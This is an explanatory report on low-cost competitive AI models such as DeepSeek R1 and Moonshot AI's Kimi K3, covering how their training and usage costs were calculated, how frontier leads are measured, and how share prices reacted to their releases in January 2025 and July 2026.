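# Low-cost AI models: how markets and governments react, and how long frontier leads last

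## What is a low-cost competitive model, and what is a frontier lead?

A low-cost competitive model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that performs close to the best in the world but costs far less to build or use. The best-known examples come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's R1 unsettled stock markets in January 2025, as did Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both times, investors and governments had to ask how long the developer of the best model can stay ahead.

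The frontier is the highest capability any AI model has reached by a given date. A frontier lead is the advantage that the developer or country with the most capable model has over a follower.

"Low-cost" can mean that a model is cheap to train, cheap to use or free to download, and none of these guarantees the others. R1 was said to be all three when it was released. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) concludes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 is free to download but that Moonshot AI priced it like a frontier product.

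### How companies build, run and sell a model

Large language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) notes that 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words for ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. The model predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It computes each prediction using its parameters, or weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers it has learned.

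Training sets those numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the model practises prediction on a huge body of text (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3). Supervised fine-tuning then shows it examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in these stages.

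Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request, so a popular model can cost more to run than it did to train.

Many recent models keep the cost of inference down with a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into separate blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek (2024). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, with the router picking 16 of 896 experts, according to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The design reduces arithmetic but does not reduce memory in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts and the operator has to keep all of them ready.

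Active parameters also give a quick estimate of training compute, using the standard rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per training token. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two developers with the same chips can get different results if they differ in algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese work needed four times the computing power of the best international work. He attributed one doubling to weaker model design and training methods, and the other to learning less from the data.

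Companies sell inference through app subscriptions or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The API price is the charge per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the text sent to the model) and output (the text it returns). In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to a price table in programmer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). At those rates, sending 20,000 tokens of documents and getting a 1,000-token answer cost 10 cents for the input and 3 cents for the output.

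A low price per token does not always mean a low price per task. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those steps as output. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that, on its standard tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 43,000 output tokens per task, while MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, used 24,000 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). At equal token prices, GLM-5.2's output would have cost about 80% more for the same tasks.

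An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through services run by its developer or its developer's partners. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on relations with China, separates fully open-source models, whose developers also release code and training data, from models released with weights alone. The word "open" can refer to either kind, but most of the "open" models in that paper are weights-only.

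Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host the model, so the developer cannot charge much more than the hosting costs. Willison found that, the day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, nine providers were offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, almost all at the same price. Publication is also hard to reverse, since the developer cannot recall copies that other people have already made. Running a large open-weight model takes much more hardware than downloading it. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running that model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI.

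A closed model can be cheaper than an open-weight one. In Willison's table, OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 Nano cost less per token than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two are not close in size or ability.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek (2025) did this with R1 to make six smaller models, and allowed everyone else to do the same.

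### Who earns money from AI

A customer's payment for an AI product passes back through a chain of firms:

- Application makers build products on top of models, such as coding assistants or customer-service agents.
- Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, train the models and sell access to them.
- Cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, run the data centres and rent out computing power.
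- Chip designers, above all Nvidia, design the accelerators that fill those data centres.
- Chip factories, such as those of Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture the accelerators.

Some firms operate at several links in the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into its own products. Others invest in firms at a neighbouring link, as Amazon has done with Anthropic and OpenAI.

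Chip companies depend on how much computing power other firms expect to need. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. (Bank of America put Chinese spending much higher, at $98 billion.) Companies commit this money years before they have the customers. News that changes forecasts of demand for computing power can therefore move a chip company's share price long before it changes the company's sales.

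A cheaper model can hurt one link in the AI supply chain and help another. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which builds AI assistants for businesses and reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's models. The application maker gained, and the model developer lost a customer. The cloud companies may have lost nothing, since Lindy's requests still have to run in a data centre. Nvidia could gain or lose, because a more efficient model needs less chip time per answer but a lower price may bring in many more requests. In January 2025 investors feared the first effect, and Nvidia's shares fell while those of Meta, a large buyer of chips, rose.

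A developer can lose its technical advantage and still keep its customers. To earn money from a model, a firm also needs what economists call complementary assets, such as distribution, data centres, software and customer trust, and publishing a model's weights does not transfer these. Taboga argues that complementary assets matter more than model rankings in determining which firms a new rival hurts.

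### Three measures of a frontier lead

Analysts measure a frontier lead in months, benchmark points or computing power. The size of the lead can vary widely depending on the measure, even for the same two countries in the same year.

The capability lag is the time, in months, between a leader first reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. DeepSeek's researchers put their V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier in April 2026. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Both estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in the comparison. They need not conflict, because a follower can be close in mathematics and further behind in breaking into computer systems.

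Measuring the lag in months is most useful to safety planners. If a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in widely used software, the lag is how long defenders have to repair them before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A government that wants a military or intelligence advantage from AI has about the same amount of time to use it. For investors, the lag is how long a developer can charge for something nobody else offers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that Axios judged to depend on frontier AI staying scarce.

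Benchmark points are the quickest measure to obtain. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a score, and developers usually publish their scores on the day of release. But there are many benchmarks, and the gap between two models varies from one to another. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, Kimi K3 was 5.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a programming test. It was 9.8 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when neither model had tools. It led both rivals on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web. Composite indexes average such results into one number, which depends on the tests included.

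Test conditions also affect scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. Moonshot AI discloses in the model card that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. The seven-point lead is therefore weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better at programming.

Investors watch benchmark scores because customers use them to decide whether a cheaper model is good enough for their work. For routine coding or summaries, a gap between the top-scoring models may not matter. Governments use the scores to judge whether their own industry is keeping up. Safety planners need the score on the particular ability that worries them, so an average is of little use.

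Points convert into months only with an assumption about pace:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points gained by the frontier per month

A follower five points behind is five months behind if the frontier rises by one point a month, and two and a half months behind if it rises by two. So when progress speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. Where records exist, looking up the date when the leader first reached the follower's current score is safer than converting points to months.

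Computing power measures what goes into a model. In Luong's comparison for 2025, the largest American training run was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest Chinese one was for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10^25. The American run was about 33 times as large, yet Luong describes the American lead in capability as narrow. Algorithmic efficiency explains part of this. If a follower's methods were four times as efficient, its 33-fold disadvantage would shrink to about eightfold.

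Governments favour this measure because they can act on it. Chips are physical goods, and export controls (rules requiring a licence to send certain technology abroad) can slow their delivery. Investors treat it as a forecast of spending. It gives safety planners some early warning, since a company has to assemble the chips before it can train the model. Computing power also limits how many customers a developer can serve, which is why Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3.

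### A short timeline

The argument that nobody can hold a lead in AI is older than DeepSeek. In 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) explains that this is the investor's term for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had just leaked, and outsiders were adapting it for as little as $100. Sernau expected customers to refuse to pay for restricted models once free ones were comparable in quality. The analysts Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), disagreed with it.

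In the 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Liang took a position between the two. He called the moats of closed developers temporary, but said that copying a technology takes time and money even when it contains no secrets. Events since then fit his view better than Sernau's. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, it conceded that two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were still stronger overall.

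- 4 May 2023: Patel and Ahmad publish the Google memo, which Sernau had circulated inside the company in early April.
- May 2024: DeepSeek's cheap V2 model starts a price war in China; on 21 May Alibaba cuts some prices by up to 97% and Baidu makes two models free for businesses.
- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3, the base model for R1.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model, under a licence that allows free commercial use.
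- July 2025: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek (2026) releases a preview of V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters.
- 16 June 2026: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, three days after its paying subscribers got access.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3 and promises the weights by 27 July.

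## How cheap were DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 in fact?

R1 was cheap to use, and the final training runs behind it were also cheap. DeepSeek has not published what it spent on the research and chips that made those runs possible. Kimi K3 is a much larger model, and Moonshot AI has not disclosed what it cost to train. Users paid only somewhat less for K3 than for its closest American rival.

Headlines about both models mixed up four different costs:

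- The final training run is the chip time that produced the released model.
- The research programme also includes earlier experiments, failed runs, data and salaries.
- The hardware is what the developer paid for chips and data centres, which it uses for many models and for serving customers.
- The price of use is what customers pay for answers.

A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware but only a few million on a final training run, because the run uses only some of the chips for a month or two.

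### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour, by an assumed rental price of $2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens of pre-training. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The whole training job comes to about 57 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips.

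The cost of turning V3 into R1 came out later in 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported.

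| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Some news reports, such as one from CTV News, put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. That covers only 5% of the chip time in the table because it leaves out the training of V3, the model R1 started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 was in addition to about $6 million for V3.

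DeepSeek states that its V3 figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. Multiplying chip hours by a rental price also leaves out salaries, data and idle chips. The R1 figure doesn't include the older A100 chips on which DeepSeek first tried its method with a 30-billion-parameter model. V3's post-training used outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model either.

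These omissions matter more than the assumed rent. At $4 an hour, the V3 run would still have cost only $11.2 million.

The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's published design and predicts about 2.5 million, roughly a tenth less than DeepSeek's figure. This supports the reported size of the final run, but it cannot show how many runs came before it.

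### Research, hardware and the American comparison

Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The final training run could not have cost hundreds of millions unless DeepSeek's published design or token count is badly wrong. The higher estimates make more sense if they cover the research programme or the hardware.

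Doubts about DeepSeek's hardware began early. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) records that Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be 24 times as many chips as the V3 cluster had. Renting them for a year at DeepSeek's own rate of $2 per chip per hour would cost $876 million. Wang's number is one executive's belief rather than a count, but it shows how much the cost of hardware can differ from the cost of a training run.

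Estimating the cost of a whole research programme normally requires company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group, compared final training runs with total research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies, it used disclosed financial figures and matched each period's spending with the models released a quarter later. DeepSeek has not published comparable accounts.

Taboga cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, for the computing cost of American training runs from the same period: about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3's figure is between one fourteenth and one thirty-fourth of these. Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim of one fiftieth, which these estimates do not support.

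OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. He may have been counting more than the AI Index does. Setting his figure beside DeepSeek's risks comparing the cost of a whole development programme with that of a single training run.

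Chip time gives a cleaner comparison than dollars. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, so much of the dollar gap between the two models comes from how the estimators priced the chips. The H100 is also better than the chip DeepSeek used, so the difference in hours slightly understates DeepSeek's saving.

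Some final training runs outside China were also small. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which has 120 billion parameters, took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). It is much smaller than V3, with only about 5 billion parameters active per token.

### Where the engineering saves money

V3 took less chip time to train than Llama 3.1 405B mostly because of its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many. Meta trained Llama on a similar amount of text, so the difference in active parameters accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip time. V3 also needs less computation each time it answers a request.

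Part of that saving disappears if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the chips holding the other experts then sit idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones, which shifts later tokens toward the underused experts. Moonshot AI refined the method for K3 by calculating the biases directly from the spread of the router's scores.

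Experts sit on different machines, so moving data between them also takes time. DeepSeek wrote software that moves most of the data while the chips are computing, which reduces the GPU-hours it pays for. K3 instead compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, as SemiAnalysis explains in *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026). K3 can therefore use 16 experts per token with about the same network traffic as its predecessor, Kimi K2, which uses eight.

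More efficient attention mainly reduces the cost of inference. Attention is the part of a model that relates each new token to earlier ones. In standard attention, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called a key and a value, for each earlier token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up memory that could be used to serve other customers. V3 stores a much smaller compressed record for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

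K3 goes further by replacing the growing store with a fixed-size memory in 69 of its 93 layers, using a Moonshot AI method called Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses the method, describes how it works. For each new token, the layer looks up the value its memory holds for that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in only the difference. Old information gradually fades. The other 24 layers keep full attention because a fixed-size memory is worse at recalling details from far back in a text.

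In Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast on inputs of a million tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The saving is smaller in everyday use because a provider has to save copies of the fixed memory during a conversation to avoid processing the same text twice. SemiAnalysis found that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, so memory use still grows.

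Low-precision arithmetic saves money on training and inference. Computers can store a number in 16 bits, or less precisely in eight or four. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in eight bits, which sped up the calculations and reduced the memory they needed. K3 stores its 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes in 16 bits. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with the less precise numbers from the fine-tuning stage onwards, instead of rounding the parameters after training.

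K3 also has attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot AI's experiments, a model with this feature needed 20% less training compute to match an ordinary one. Moonshot AI says that all its changes together, including better data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. But the company used these gains to build a bigger model. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from 32 billion in K2 (*Kimi K2*, 2025), so each token takes more than three times as much arithmetic.

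### What is known about K3's training cost

Moonshot AI has not published K3's training cost or GPU-hours. NVIDIA, which also hosts K3, lists the size of the model's text and image training data as undisclosed. Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the V3 calculation for K3 without the number of training tokens.

If Moonshot AI trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, pre-training would have taken roughly 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. That is about three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The real number of tokens could be much higher.

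Later stages of training probably added a good deal more to the cost. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in which a model can practise tasks) for K3's reinforcement learning and evaluation. The company also trained nine specialised teacher models and distilled them into the final one. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, but that figure can't be used to estimate the cost of work on this scale.

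Moonshot AI trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba's cloud business, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied this but did not deny the deal. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of that size would cost about $29 million a month, but no source gives the length of the training run or the rent Moonshot AI paid.

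The US government says that Moonshot AI also bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. American rules bar the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot AI wants more of these chips for a larger successor, Kimi K4, according to two people with knowledge of its plans cited in The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (2026).

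Any single cost figure warrants caution. In November 2025, for example, reports put the training cost of K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, at $4.6 million. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that no single figure could capture exploration and failed experiments (Zhang, 2025).

### What R1 cost to use

R1 was far cheaper for customers than the closest alternative, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. According to Taboga's comparison, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. A question with 2,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of reasoning and answer would have cost 2.3 cents with R1 and 63 cents with o1-preview.

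The gap was narrower for customers who did not need a reasoning model. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, four to five times R1's prices. It also produced fewer tokens per answer because it did not write out long chains of reasoning first.

### What K3 cost to use

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described K3's prices as well below those of the premium models it competed with, which was true per token. The table uses Taboga's figures, with prices in dollars per million tokens. The suite cost is the cost of running the nine evaluations that make up Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

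| Model | Input price | Output price | Suite cost | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 32.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 176.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52.0 |

K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the same tests cost only 29% less because K3 used more tokens. It generated about 130 million output tokens, compared with 63 million for the median model. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of K3's $2,437 total cost. If the two models had a similar mix of input and output, K3 must have used roughly 20% to 40% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol.

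The saving is even smaller on another Artificial Analysis measure, cost per task. K3 cost $0.95, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04, GLM-5.2 $0.47 and Claude Fable 5 $2.75, according to DeepLearning.AI. Dividing each model's suite cost by its cost per task gives a different number of tasks for each model, so the two measures probably weight the tests differently. K3 cost less than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, by 9% per task and 29% for the whole suite.

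Moonshot AI's own comparisons are more favourable. According to The Indian Express, the company says K3 cost 60% to 80% less than competing frontier models on several coding tests. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, K3 scored four points below Claude Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. Such results can be accurate for particular jobs, but developers choose which ones to publish, so the independent suite is a better guide to the general saving.

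For coding agents, the price of repeated input can matter more than the price of output, because an agent resends most of the same files and conversation to the model at every step. Moonshot AI charges a discounted $0.30 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed, and says such input makes up over 90% of the total in coding work. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for its tests, the median step has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. With K3, that input would cost 43 cents at full price, or about 8 cents if 90% of it qualified for the discount. The output would cost less than a cent.

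The software around the model also affects the cost. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares four agent programs on the same 30 machine-learning tasks. One of them, MLEvolve, produced a lot of output and never reused earlier input. It was the most expensive of the four when run with K3, because K3's output cost the researchers $13.99 per million tokens, compared with $3.12 for GLM-5.2.

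K3 was also slow. At the speed in the table, a 10,000-token answer takes K3 about five minutes, compared with about two and a half for GPT-5.6 Sol and under one for GLM-5.2. DeepLearning.AI reports 62 tokens per second for K3, which would make it nearly as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Speed depends on the provider and how busy its servers are, so both measurements may be right.

Customers who mainly wanted a low price had better choices than K3. GLM-5.2 completed the test suite for 71% less, although it scored 51 on the index to K3's 57. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, less than half as many as K3, and DeepSeek designed it to make very long inputs cheaper to process.

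Publishing K3's weights did not immediately lower its price. On 30 July 2026, SemiAnalysis found that every provider offering K3 on the OpenRouter marketplace charged at least Moonshot AI's own prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. The model's size is a likely reason, since it is too large for a single server with Nvidia's B200 chips. It fits on one with the newer B300s, but in SemiAnalysis's tests that server ran short of memory for stored text when handling more than eight requests at a time.

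## Why did share prices fall, and what did investors infer?

In January 2025, investors sold shares in the companies that supply AI data centres with chips and electricity, because R1 made them doubt how much hardware AI would need. In July 2026, after K3 came out, shares in other Chinese developers of open-weight models fell the most. Chip companies' shares also fell, but they had been falling for weeks, and nobody has separated K3's effect from that of other causes.

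### January 2025: a fall that came a week late

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, a public holiday in the United States, but share prices moved mainly between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January. American Google searches for DeepSeek climbed all week and peaked on 28 January (Zhao 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of the social network, also dates the event to 27 January rather than to R1's release.

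On that Monday Nvidia fell 17% and lost about $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history at the time, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By mid-afternoon the chip designer Broadcom was down over 19% and TSMC's US-listed shares more than 15%, according to McKenna (2025), *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Oracle, an investor in the new $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, had lost about 15%. Two power companies fell further, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter.

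The fall in power companies' share prices is good evidence that investors feared lower demand from AI developers, since DeepSeek does not compete with power companies. DeepSeek reported training a competitive model on about 2,000 chips. If American developers could do the same, they would order fewer chips and need fewer data centres and less electricity. Vey-Sern Ling, of the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain", because that case rested on heavy spending by a few large cloud companies.

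Others rejected this reasoning the same day. In *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, Kahn (2025) pointed to the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century economist's observation that more efficient use of a resource tended to raise total consumption of it. If a new model halves the computing needed for each answer, total demand for computing falls only if customers ask for less than twice as many answers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same point on social media. Investors who sold Nvidia were therefore betting on how customers would respond to lower prices as well as on DeepSeek's engineering.

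### July 2026: a fall already under way

Moonshot AI launched K3 in the early hours of 17 July in China, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Repricing*. Midnight in Beijing was noon on Thursday 16 July in New York, so American investors traded that morning without the news. Chip shares fell 4.3% that day. Reuters' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026) attributed the fall to very high expectations for the sector and did not mention K3.

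On Friday Asian markets could react to both the American chip sell-off and K3. Shares fell 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo, and TSMC dropped 7.3% (Choe, *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, 2026). South Korea's market, where the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix are listed, was closed for a holiday. In Hong Kong, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) fell 28.49%. American losses were smaller, with the S&P 500 index of large companies closing down 1% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4% (NBC Palm Springs, *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market*, 2026).

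On Monday 20 July, Z.ai's shares fell another 19.56%, but some other Chinese shares rose. Alibaba gained after previewing a new model, and the chipmaker SMIC climbed as much as 5.4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

Investors drew several conclusions from K3, some of them conflicting. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reported a loss of confidence that American firms could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. Steve Hou, of the research firm Silicon Data, told Ji and Pedone for *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that he expected good open models to put pressure on frontier developers' prices. ChinaTechNews said memory-chip makers were likely to benefit because a model of K3's size needs so much memory. The fund manager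 Gary Tan expected open-source AI to spread faster in China and to raise demand for memory and networking hardware. A Morningstar analyst called the selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft "misplaced" because he did not expect American companies to adopt Chinese models to save money.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change came from a particular piece of news. They choose an event window, the days over which they expect investors to react, and estimate the expected return, the price change that would have happened without the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and adding it up over the window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

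The expected return has to come from a model. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), which applies the method to company reports, tries three. One takes the share's average return over the previous year. Another, the market model, estimates how closely the share has followed the whole market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β is its usual change for each 1% change in the market. The third model adds other factors, such as company size. The researchers estimate these from 250 days of prices and compare windows of one, three and five days on either side of the event.

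Suppose Nvidia has an α of zero and a β of 2. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% on 27 January 2025, so Nvidia's expected return was −3%. Its actual return was −17%, which leaves an abnormal return of −14%. The index also fell 1.5% over 16 and 17 July 2026, but Nvidia lost 4.6%, so its abnormal return was only −1.6%.

This adjustment can remove part of the effect being measured. By July 2026 chip companies made up over 20% of the S&P 500, according to an adviser quoted by Reuters, so any fall in chip shares caused by K3 also lowered the market return. A more basic problem is confounding news, meaning other events in the same window that move the same shares. The market model removes market-wide moves, but it cannot separate the effects of two pieces of chip news on the same day.

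### Taboga's comparison of the two falls

Taboga compares price changes in the two episodes but does not estimate abnormal returns. He measures each change from the close on the first date to the close on the last, so his 2025 window covers one trading day and his 2026 window covers two.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology | −4.2% | −4.4% |
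| World semiconductors | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| US-listed chip companies (PHLX index) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | not available | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | not available | −1.8% |
| Z.ai | not available | −35.1% |
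| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The two American indexes fell by almost the same amount each time, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga's explanation is that R1 was news about the cost of making AI. If developers could train and run a frontier model for a fraction of the assumed cost, analysts had forecast too much demand for chips. K3 came with no claim of such savings and cost nearly as much to use as its American rivals. In Taboga's view, investors learned from K3 that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price, which mainly hurt companies selling similar products.

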